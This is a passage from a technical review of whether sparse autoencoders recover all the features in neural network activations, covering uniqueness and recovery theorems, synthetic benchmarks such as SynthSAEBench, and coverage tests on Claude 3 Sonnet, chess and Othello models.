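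Their first theorem compares the true dictionary with any rival that also reproduces every activation exactly. The rival has width $m$ and at most $k$ active latents, and both dictionaries must satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, $\|Dz\| \ge \gamma\|z\|$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, on vectors with at most twice as many non-zero entries as the dictionary may have active latents. Call the rival efficient if at least one of these holds:

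- $m = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$

The theorem is that an efficient rival must be the true dictionary, with the same strengths, except that its columns may be in a different order. An exact dictionary therefore needs at least $K$ active latents, and a narrower one needs at least $2K$ on some input. Peng and colleagues give an analogy. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could coin one word for the pair, but would then need that word plus a word for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own.

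The proof starts from a set $S$ of $K$ true features. Each activation built from $S$ lies in the span of some $k$ of the rival's columns. There are finitely many choices of columns, and by richness finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover all the activations, so a single choice must span everything that $S$ spans. This gives $k \ge K$. If the widths and sparsities are equal, the two spans coincide. The proof then takes two sets of true features that share only feature $i$. Their spans intersect in the line along $v_i$, and the matching spans of the rival intersect in the line along one of its columns, so that column must be $v_i$. For narrower rivals, the proof links each true direction to the rival columns needed to build it. If $k < 2K$, a matching argument assigns each true direction a different column, which is impossible when $m < M$.

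For randomly placed directions, the price of a narrow dictionary is much higher than a factor of two. By a result of Meera Sitharam and colleagues, for which Peng and colleagues give a new proof, an exact dictionary of width $m > d$ then needs

$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, a dictionary with 10% fewer latents than features would need at least 411 active latents on some input, however small $K$ is.

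The uniqueness theorem does not rule out wrong dictionaries that are wider than the true one and use more active latents. This gap matters in practice because people who train autoencoders on language models don't know $M$ or $K$.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) allow for an unknown number of features and do not require every combination to occur, but they require that features rarely occur together. For any two features, the fraction of one's occurrences that include the other must be far below $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of features. With a million features, that is far below 0.1%. They also assume nearly perpendicular directions, a small fixed limit on active features, and strengths that aren't tiny on average. They prove that any other exact factorisation of the data that meets these conditions has either nearly the same directions or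 a finer set, in which several directions add up to each original one. In their simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the overlap between features approached $1/\sqrt{M}$.

### Common features come first

Real autoencoders are probably too narrow to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem deals with this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active on an input, number the features from most to least common, and let

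$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

be the combined frequency of all those beyond the first $m$. For any target $\eta < 1$ there is a constant $C$, independent of $m$ and $M$, such that a dictionary of width $m$ recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

A feature counts as recovered here if some column has a cosine similarity above $\eta$ with $v_i$ and some latent, given a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature, with an F1 score above $\eta$. The F1 score combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. As width grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer features.

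The theorem rests on all of the following:

- Activations are exact sums of one-dimensional features with non-negative strengths.
- The true and learned dictionaries both satisfy the lower restricted isometry condition.
- Every input has exactly $K$ active features, and the learned dictionary may use up to $K$ latents.
- Given which features are active, their strengths are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a joint density bounded above and below.
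- Whenever feature $i$ is active, each other feature $j$ is absent with at least some fixed probability $\rho$.
- Training reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible for that width and sparsity.

The argument begins with a simple comparison, the dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common true directions. Its error is at most $K\,T(m)$, so the error of a learned dictionary with nearly the best loss can't be much larger. The learned dictionary must therefore reconstruct most inputs that contain a sufficiently common feature well. The hard step is to show that if it reconstructs a set $S$ of true features well, a single set of latents spans almost the same space as $S$. Many different sets of latents could otherwise each handle a small part of that space. Restricted isometry prevents this, because under it codes can only change gradually between neighbouring activations. The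 proof then compares sets of true features that share only feature $i$, as before, and finds the one latent that the corresponding sets of latents share. This step depends on $\rho$ because, for every other feature, feature $i$ must sometimes appear without it.

The number of features the theorem covers depends heavily on their frequencies. If $p_i$ falls off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, this number grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, it grows like the square root of the width, so with a hundred times as many latents, the theorem covers ten times as many features. At $\alpha = 1$, which is roughly the pattern of word frequencies in text, the theorem covers no features unless the dictionary has nearly as many latents as there are features.

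The constant $C$ is also a problem, because following the proof with $K = 10$ and $\gamma = 1/2$ gives a value above $10^{300}$. The theorem therefore establishes that common features are recovered first, but it can't be used to predict how many features a real autoencoder will recover. Peng and colleagues don't think their bound is tight, and their simulated autoencoders recovered far more features than it guarantees. They also report that features persist across widths in two text-embedding models, as expected from the theorem. A third theorem extends the result on when latents fire to cover child features that never occur without their parent. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and verified them in the proof checker Lean.

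### Where the training loss has its minimum

Peng and colleagues' second theorem considers only learned dictionaries that satisfy a restricted isometry condition, and it fixes their sparsity in advance. An ordinary training loss doesn't enforce that condition, so a different dictionary could minimise it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simplified autoencoder that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder and has no biases and no L1 penalty. They assume that features are independent, that each is absent with probability $S$, and that no two directions have a positive cosine similarity. They prove that as $S$ approaches 1, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss and the latents reproduce the true strengths. If the width equals the number of features, no other minimum exists. Recovery is possible because, when features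 are extremely rare, almost every non-zero activation contains only one feature, so no others interfere with it.

Forbidding positive cosines between features severely limits how many features the result can cover. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this condition, so the result covers at most 2,000 features in a space of 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow.

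At ordinary levels of sparsity, Cui and colleagues find two kinds of error, which they call shrinking and vanishing. In one example, feature 1 has its own dimension, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. If the features have strengths (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and an autoencoder with the true directions outputs (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2 has shrunk to a fifth of its strength, and feature 3 has vanished. Their other example has three directions at 120 degrees and fails in the same way as the earlier color example, in which salmon was mistaken for dark red.

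In both examples, the dictionary is correct and the strengths are wrong. For the opposite pair, no loss could fix this, because the activation depends only on the difference between the two features' strengths. This is a limit of the data, although Cui and colleagues present such cases as limits of sparse autoencoders. The example does show that perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct strengths, since the squared error in the strengths is 1.28.

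Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their analysis, which also assumes very rare features, an autoencoder with more latents than features can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any feature. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem. Their approximate loss counts only inputs with a single active feature, so it leaves out the varied combinations that would expose a wrong dictionary, and it doesn't penalize extra latents. The dictionary that points right, left, up and down has the same fault. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which fixes some latents to directions already known.

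### The gap left by a one-step encoder

Even if the decoder has exactly the right directions, a sparse autoencoder may not find the best sparse code for an activation. Finding that code normally means solving an optimisation problem for each activation separately. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one function that takes little computation and applies it to every activation, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between its codes and the best ones. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

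*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover feature strengths exactly when there are more features ($M$) than dimensions ($d$) and two or more features may be active at once, even if restricted isometry makes the problem solvable. Let $G = W_{\text{enc}}V$, so that $G_{ij}$ is what latent $i$ receives, before the ReLU, from feature $j$ at strength 1. When only feature $i$ is active, latent $i$ must output 1, so $G_{ii} = 1$. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active, latent $i$ receives $1 + G_{ij}$ and must still output 1, so $G_{ij} = 0$. This holds for every pair, so $G$ must be the $M \times M$ identity matrix, which has rank $M$. But $G$ maps through a $d$-dimensional space, so its rank is at most $d$, which is less than $M$. The proof also covers TopK and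 JumpReLU, because they too output the values they keep without changing them.

This worst-case result means that the encoder gets at least one code wrong, perhaps only slightly, but it doesn't show how often this happens. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the result is compatible with earlier guarantees for autoencoders, because those assume random codes and an encoder that starts close to the answer, and hold only with high probability.

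To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and learned strengths. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising each code separately did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding beat the autoencoder by more than 10% on the strengths and by about 10% on the directions. A poor encoder can also damage the dictionary, since the decoder learns from the codes it receives. The gap was slightly larger in an experiment with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the encoders trained directly on the true codes. None of these tests used TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders, and the features were uncorrelated.

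O'Neill and colleagues also trained autoencoders on GPT-2. Latents from the encoder with a hidden layer were easier to explain, with a median F1 score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the standard design. They take this as evidence against the view that encoders should stay simple. The result doesn't fully answer the worry Bricken and colleagues raised in 2023, that a powerful encoder could extract information the network itself can't use. A latent can be easy to explain even if it represents such information.

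### Whether training gets there

Training can also stall. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires equally for both features and outputs their average direction, while the other is dead, meaning it never fires. A perfect solution exists, but the loss stays at 1 because small changes to the encoder or the decoder don't reduce it, and the dead latent receives no training signal to make it fire. This helps explain why engineers reset dead latents during training.

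Chen and colleagues' training method, bias adaptation, provably avoids such traps under strict conditions. It adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at a chosen rate. The version they analyse fixes a negative bias from the start and makes the outputs so small that the latents don't influence one another. With enough random latents, each feature has one that is already partly aligned with it. The negative bias keeps that latent silent on most inputs without the feature, so each training step moves it closer to the feature's direction. They prove that, with high probability, every feature gets its own latent, with a cosine similarity approaching 1, after a constant number of steps.

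The guarantee needs random feature directions, data without noise and the low co-occurrence described above. Features must also be about equally common, up to logarithmic factors, and often strongly active. The required width is enormous, roughly $M(1/p)^s$ for a firing rate $p$ and $s$ equally strong features per input. When $p = 0.01$ and $s = 3$, that is a million latents per feature. In simulations where the latents could influence one another, a few per feature were enough, because once one latent has learned a feature, the remaining error no longer pushes others towards it. Unequal frequencies were a bigger problem, and recovery with a single target rate dropped sharply when half the features appeared less than about 0.3 times as often as the rest. A variant with several groups of latents, each with its own target rate, did better, but the theorem does not cover it.

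### Assumptions that language models are likely to break

Language models probably violate several of these conditions at once. Their activations are unlikely to be exact sums of one-dimensional features, since models represent weekdays and months in circles. Peng and colleagues reply that single directions with correlated activity could also produce such shapes, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the question as unresolved. Sparse autoencoders also don't reconstruct activations exactly, as the results for Claude 3 Sonnet showed.

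The number of active features surely varies between tokens, and no one knows the right value to aim for. If it is close to the number of latents that fire on each token in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is in the hundreds, then it is far from the limit where Cui and colleagues prove full recovery, with only one feature active at a time.

Co-occurrence is probably the most serious problem. A feature for Labradors may never be active without one for dogs, which violates the requirement that each feature sometimes appear without each of the others. Chen and colleagues' limit on co-occurrence is stricter, and ordinary related topics would exceed it. Some features also exclude each other. The current token can't be both "the" and "of", so the features for those tokens are never active together, which violates the strong richness condition in Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem. Their theorem about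 common features allows such exclusions, but it requires widely spread strengths, so it doesn't apply to features that are simply on or off.

Feature frequencies are likely to be very uneven, as word frequencies are. This violates the balance condition behind the training guarantee, which weakens or removes the assurance that training will find common features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that these violations can go unnoticed during training, because an autoencoder still returns a reconstruction when they occur.

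## Completeness where every true feature is known

Researchers who make synthetic data know every true feature, so they can calculate completeness by checking an autoencoder's latents against the full list.

The reported share of features recovered ranges from almost none to 99.9%. Differences in the autoencoders, the data, and the measures of recovery each account for part of this range.

### Scores that can disagree

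Let $v_1, \dots, v_M$ be the true directions and $d_1, \dots, d_m$ the decoder columns, all of length 1. The simplest score for feature $i$ is its best cosine match, $\max_j v_i \cdot d_j$. Researchers either average this score over the features or report the fraction of features whose score exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. One latent can be the best match for several features.

One-to-one matching rules that out. An algorithm pairs features with latents, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the average over the pairs:

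$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, M)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |v_i \cdot d_j| .$$

Despite its name, this measure is an average cosine. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same initials for the correlation between true and learned strengths. The score also depends on the divisor. If the dictionary has fewer entries than there are features, the unmatched features don't lower the score.

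Uniqueness measures duplication. Find each latent's best-matching feature, count how many different features turn up, and divide by the number of latents.

The remaining scores measure how well each latent's firing detects its best-matching feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines the two, and studies usually average it over latents.

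A small example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the features for dogs, cats and cars point at right angles to one another, are equally common and never occur together. Here are three flawed dictionaries with three latents each:

- In the doubled dictionary, two latents point along "dog" and fire for dogs. The other points midway between "cat" and "car" and fires for both.
- In the tilted dictionary, each latent fires for exactly one feature, but its decoder column leans towards another, with a cosine of 0.8 to its own feature and 0.6 to the other.
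- In the loose dictionary, the directions are exact, but each latent also fires for one wrong feature.

| Dictionary | Mean best cosine | MCC | Uniqueness | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Tilted | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The doubled and tilted dictionaries have the same mean best cosine. The loose dictionary has the highest MCC but the lowest F1. The doubled dictionary has an F1 of 0.89 even though cats and cars have no latent of their own, because F1 is averaged over latents and the dog detector is counted twice.

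### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran their synthetic test in two versions. Both used random feature directions, strengths close to 1 and an average of 20 active features per input. In the long-tailed version, where most designs recovered 7–9% of the features, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to three in a million. In the easier version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true number of features and the average number active per input.

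When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. When feature frequencies had a long tail, TopK recovered 43%, still far more than the other three, although all four explained about the same share of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

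These percentages give a feature that occurs three times in a million inputs the same weight as one that occurs sixty thousand times. Recovery looks more complete when features are weighted by how often they occur. If the recovered features were the most common ones, 8% of the features would account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% for nearly 99%. Which measure matters more depends on whether one is looking for rare features.

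The 99.9% also measures only directions, and the latents were probably much less accurate at identifying which features were active. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features of strength 1 add interference of roughly $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ to every reading. An active feature's own signal is only about 1, and some of the 3,180 inactive features could exceed that by chance. By a rough calculation, even if each encoder row equaled the true direction of its feature, only about 7 of the 20 latents that TopK keeps would be correct. Training can still find the directions because interference tends to average out over many inputs.

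Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation directly.

### A larger benchmark with family trees

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Only one sibling can be active at a time, and a child activates more strongly when its parent does. Random correlations also link features across trees.

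The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that autoencoders for language models are always too narrow. At most a quarter of the features can therefore have their own latent, which caps completeness regardless of training.

Five autoencoder designs were trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts for each. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The comparison favours the probes, which also had a firing threshold tuned for each feature. Even so, linear probes can detect these features almost perfectly from the activations, so missing information can't explain the autoencoders' lower score.

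As L0 rose, recall increased and precision decreased, and no L0 brought both close to 1. A latent that fires more readily detects more of its feature's occurrences but also responds to more interference.

The benchmark also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while recovering the true features poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, taking the one that best fits the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on what remains. They had the highest explained variance of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 1,536 and 256, with features overlapping more in the smaller spaces. As overlap increased, the other designs' reconstruction got worse, while Matching Pursuit's improved even as its MCC and F1 fell. They attribute this to its more flexible encoder,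 which can use accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

When each feature's strength varied more widely in the data, MCC improved but F1 fell, because weak activations became hard to tell from interference. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1. This fits earlier evidence of hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features.

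In March 2026 Chanin improved on the 0.88 by setting Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the benchmark in a loop, with occasional suggestions, as *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes. F1 reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, matching the probes. One change was an encoder that compares its first reconstruction with the activation and makes a single correction. Bussmann, also using Claude agents, reported an F1 of 0.989 after switching off active latents whose removal would barely affect the reconstruction.

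Chanin's MCC rose much less, from 0.78 to 0.84. The result resembles the tilted dictionary above, in which latents fire at the right times but their directions are somewhat wrong. Width explains most of the remaining shortfall. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 columns on the true strengths, in effect a perfect encoder, MCC was still only about 0.87. A reconstruction loss rewards a column for pointing partly towards features that have no latent but often occur with the column's own feature.

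These gains may not carry over to language models. Chanin suspects that Claude over-optimised for this one synthetic model. Early tests on real activations were inconclusive, and the correction step seemed to break at the strength that had worked best on the benchmark.

### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran a smaller experiment that Lionel Levine had posed as an open problem. The data had 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight features active at once. In some settings, features came in parent-child pairs, and the child was active only when its parent was. Plascencia tested when an autoencoder of the original L1 design recovers such features and when it merges them. Full recovery required a separate latent for each of the 256 features, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between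 latent and feature.

Neither outcome occurred in 200 training runs across ten settings. Explained variance was above 99%, but the median feature's best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. The all-or-nothing criterion is strict enough that even TopK's 99.9% in the earlier test would fail it. But partial recovery was also low in these runs, and no setting matched more than 3.6% of the features on average.

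Doubling the training length in the best-aligned 256-latent setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also ran 3,300 fits with ordinary small-batch training, covering all 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and width in Levine's plan. None recovered the dictionary, though a third had only 128 latents, too few to do so. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents helped more than any other change, but it raised the share of features matched only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

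The number of active latents may explain why reconstruction was so good. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, so at least 75 latents were active on an average input, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many active, an autoencoder can reproduce almost any activation without having learned the true features. The penalties also did little to encourage sparse codes, since even the strongest would reduce a lone feature of strength 1 by only 0.01. If the autoencoders had used the true directions, their one-step encoders would have made interference errors that a dense code can avoid.

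A stronger penalty might therefore help, but the results don't clearly support this, since alignment was best at a penalty of 0.003 and worse at 0.01. Plascencia tested only the L1 design and one set of true directions, so the study doesn't show how TopK, which limits L0 directly, would perform on the same data.

### Why the results differ so much

Korznikov and colleagues' data are far more crowded than SynthSAEBench's. Compressed sensing gives $k\ln(m/k)$ as a rough estimate of the dimensions needed to find the $k$ active features among $m$, and a standard L1 solver needs about twice that many when the directions are random and known. The estimate assumes that all features are equally likely, leaves out the work of learning the directions, and does not cover a one-step encoder. The table compares it with the dimensions available and adds the average cosine between a feature and its nearest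 neighbour, estimated for random directions.

| Data | Features $m$ | Active $k$ | Dimensions needed (rough count) | Dimensions available | Nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 203 | 100 | 0.37 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 420 | 768 | 0.15 |
| Choi and colleagues, smallest | 3,072 | 60 | 472 | 768 | 0.13 |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 12,288 | 60 | 639 | 768 | 0.15 |
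| Plascencia, no nesting | 256 | 8 | 55 | 64 | 0.37 |

Korznikov and colleagues' activations have about half the dimensions that the count requires, while SynthSAEBench's have nearly twice as many as required. It is therefore much harder to tell which features are active in the first dataset, though TopK still learned 99.9% of the feature directions there.

The scores also measure different things. Korznikov and colleagues report a share of all 3,200 features. The MCC of 0.78 on SynthSAEBench is an average over 4,096 latents, which leaves out 12,288 of the benchmark's 16,384 features. Even a perfect MCC would mean only 25% completeness, so the benchmark's higher scores are not evidence that autoencoders find most features.

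Training choices may matter as much as the data. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench. Their Matryoshka autoencoders had a mean best cosine of 0.31 with $k = 20$ and 0.38 with $k = 100$, far below the MCC of 0.78 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtained with the same design. Both groups used the same data, so the gap must come from how each trained its autoencoders or calculated the scores.

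TopK again did best in those runs, at 0.64 and 0.83. This fits poorly with Korznikov and colleagues' view that TopK's success was an artefact of their simple setup. They base that view on language-model benchmarks, where TopK autoencoders with frozen random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones. But those benchmarks don't measure recovery, so the comparison can't show whether TopK recovers more features in language models.

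But TopK does not always do better. Choi and colleagues tested 16 kinds of synthetic data, combining four feature counts with four degrees of imbalance in how often features occur. With 3,072 equally common features, ReLU and TopK autoencoders both had an average matched cosine of 0.98. With 9,216 features, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK 0.23. With 12,288, ReLU scored 0.37 and TopK 0.18, little better than random directions would score. Recovery also fell as feature frequencies became more uneven. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the data may explain why earlier studies reported both success and failure.

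All of these datasets had enough dimensions by the rough count, and they evidently held enough information too, because Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, recovered nearly all the directions and strengths in all 16 settings from the same number of samples and passes through the data. The failures in these settings therefore came from the autoencoders and their training. ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation, a solver searches for a sparse set of strengths under an L1 penalty. The method then refits the chosen strengths without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage, before updating the dictionary. A further term discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

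Replacing the encoder only after training helps much less. With 3,072 features, recomputing the feature strengths raised their correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU design. With 12,288 features and a poor TopK dictionary, the correlation stayed at 0.02. The more accurate strengths have to be available while the dictionary is being trained.

ConSDL's success also qualifies the lesson from Matching Pursuit, because it shows that a more powerful encoding step does not always overfit. However, Choi and colleagues' features occurred independently, while SynthSAEBench combines feature hierarchies and correlations with a dictionary that is deliberately too narrow. ConSDL's results don't show how well it would work under those conditions.

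### Are synthetic data a fair test?

Real activations may look nothing like these. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that there may be "unknown unknowns" that no one has thought to model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that, besides curved features such as the circle of weekdays, real activations may contain a dense part that a sparse dictionary leaves unexplained.

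Both groups reply that their synthetic data are the easier case. Every feature is a linear direction, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a design that fails on these data is very unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic features are independent, write that more realism "would only increase the difficulty".

The reply is convincing about curved and dense structure, which a sparse sum of directions can't express neatly. It is weaker on crowding. SynthSAEBench has more realistic correlations and hierarchy than Korznikov and colleagues' data, yet Matryoshka autoencoders scored far better on it than on the simpler data. A real model could also be less crowded than 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream. With a million features, the rough count of dimensions needed is about 1,840 if 100 features are active at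 once, which fits, but about 4,870 if 300 are active, which is too many. Nobody knows which number of active features is closer to the truth.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that neighbouring features in SynthSAEBench overlap as much as they would if a model of Gemma-2-2B's size had a billion features. This is weak evidence that the benchmark is demanding, because overlap grows very slowly with the number of features. It also does not reflect how many features are active together, which determines how much interference a latent receives.

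Three patterns found on SynthSAEBench also appear on language models. Matryoshka autoencoders do well on benchmark tasks despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on the tasks, and autoencoders trail supervised probes. This agreement is some indirect evidence that SynthSAEBench captures real difficulties. It can't show that autoencoders recover a similar percentage of features in language models, because the true features of those models are unknown.

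## Completeness in trained networks

Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers who study trained language models have to judge autoencoders by proxies. To estimate completeness, some researchers list things a network must represent and look for a latent for each. Others study what the autoencoder's reconstructions leave out.

### London boroughs and chemical elements

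The best-known list test, from May 2024, used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet short phrases that each named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman was too broad, but one that mentioned these physicists and "especially" Feynman just passed.

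Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million latents.

The autoencoder has not necessarily missed features for the other 40% of boroughs, because the middle layer may not have a separate direction for each one. The network's ability to list the boroughs shows only that the knowledge is somewhere in its weights. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together identify New York City. The network itself might represent some boroughs in the same way.

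They also measured how coverage depends on frequency, using 100–200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods per category. The chance that a concept had its own latent rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}},$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that ever fire. The same rule fitted all three dictionaries. The largest had about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the encoder and decoder of such an autoencoder would contain about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

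The rule agrees with the synthetic tests, in which Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders recover common features first. Its cause is less certain. The autoencoders were trained on text that closely resembled Sonnet's own training text, so a rare element might lack a latent either because it seldom appeared in the autoencoder's training data or because Sonnet never formed a separate feature for it. The frequencies are also approximate, since a text search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

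### More candidates, higher scores

Gao and colleagues tested a broader list of 61 yes-or-no properties, including sentiment and the language of a text. For each property, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent in turn and kept the best result. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally scored better. But the classifiers used each latent's value before TopK sets most of them to zero, so a latent's score could benefit from its values on inputs where it never fires. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the list relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

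Picking the best latent for each property can also inflate the scores of wider dictionaries, because they have more candidates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) demonstrated this on image models, using photographs whose contents people had labelled. An untrained autoencoder's matching scores rose steadily as its width increased from 128 to 4,096. Higher coverage in a wider dictionary is therefore convincing only if it exceeds the gain from an untrained dictionary of the same width. The borough test is less affected, since it considers five latents at every width.

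Rarity also mattered in the image models, where the same study found no dedicated latent for purple underparts in birds, a feature that few of the photographs show. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), which also used image models, found that coverage of labelled concepts levelled off beyond a certain dictionary size.

### Networks that have to track a board

The rules of a board game determine much of what a good network must represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on 20 million random games of Othello and the other on 16 million human games of chess. Although the training data contained only lists of moves, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the board position from either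 model's activations.

In chess and Othello, the properties of a board position serve as the list of features to look for. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128 such properties. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage takes the best F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property, and averages over the set of properties $G$:

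$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\, \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\; F_1\big(f_i > t\,f_i^{\max};\; g\big).$$

Here a latent counts as firing when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum value. Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together recover the board. The researchers used 1,000 games to find the latents that predicted each property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents fired, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting board. The best scores were as follows.

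| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A coverage of 0.48 is an average of F1 scores, so it does not mean that 48% of the properties have a latent. Suppose five latents each fire only on a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so the best F1 score is 0.33. Together they detect the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect. The gap between the two columns suggests that the dictionaries contain most of the information about the board but divide it differently than the researchers' list does.

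Part of the mismatch may come from the game. Late in Othello about 60 squares hold a disc, so an autoencoder with fewer than 60 active latents cannot give each disc its own latent. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that latents in another Othello model fire far more densely than those in language models. Low coverage in Othello may therefore be a poor guide to language models. But coverage was no better in chess, where the board never holds more than 32 pieces.

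Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 latents raised both scores, even when L0 and the effect on the model's predictions stayed the same. Some of the rise in coverage could come from having twice as many candidate latents.

### Two names in one sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) applied a similar idea to a language model on one narrow task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that do this. The paper described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two first appear.

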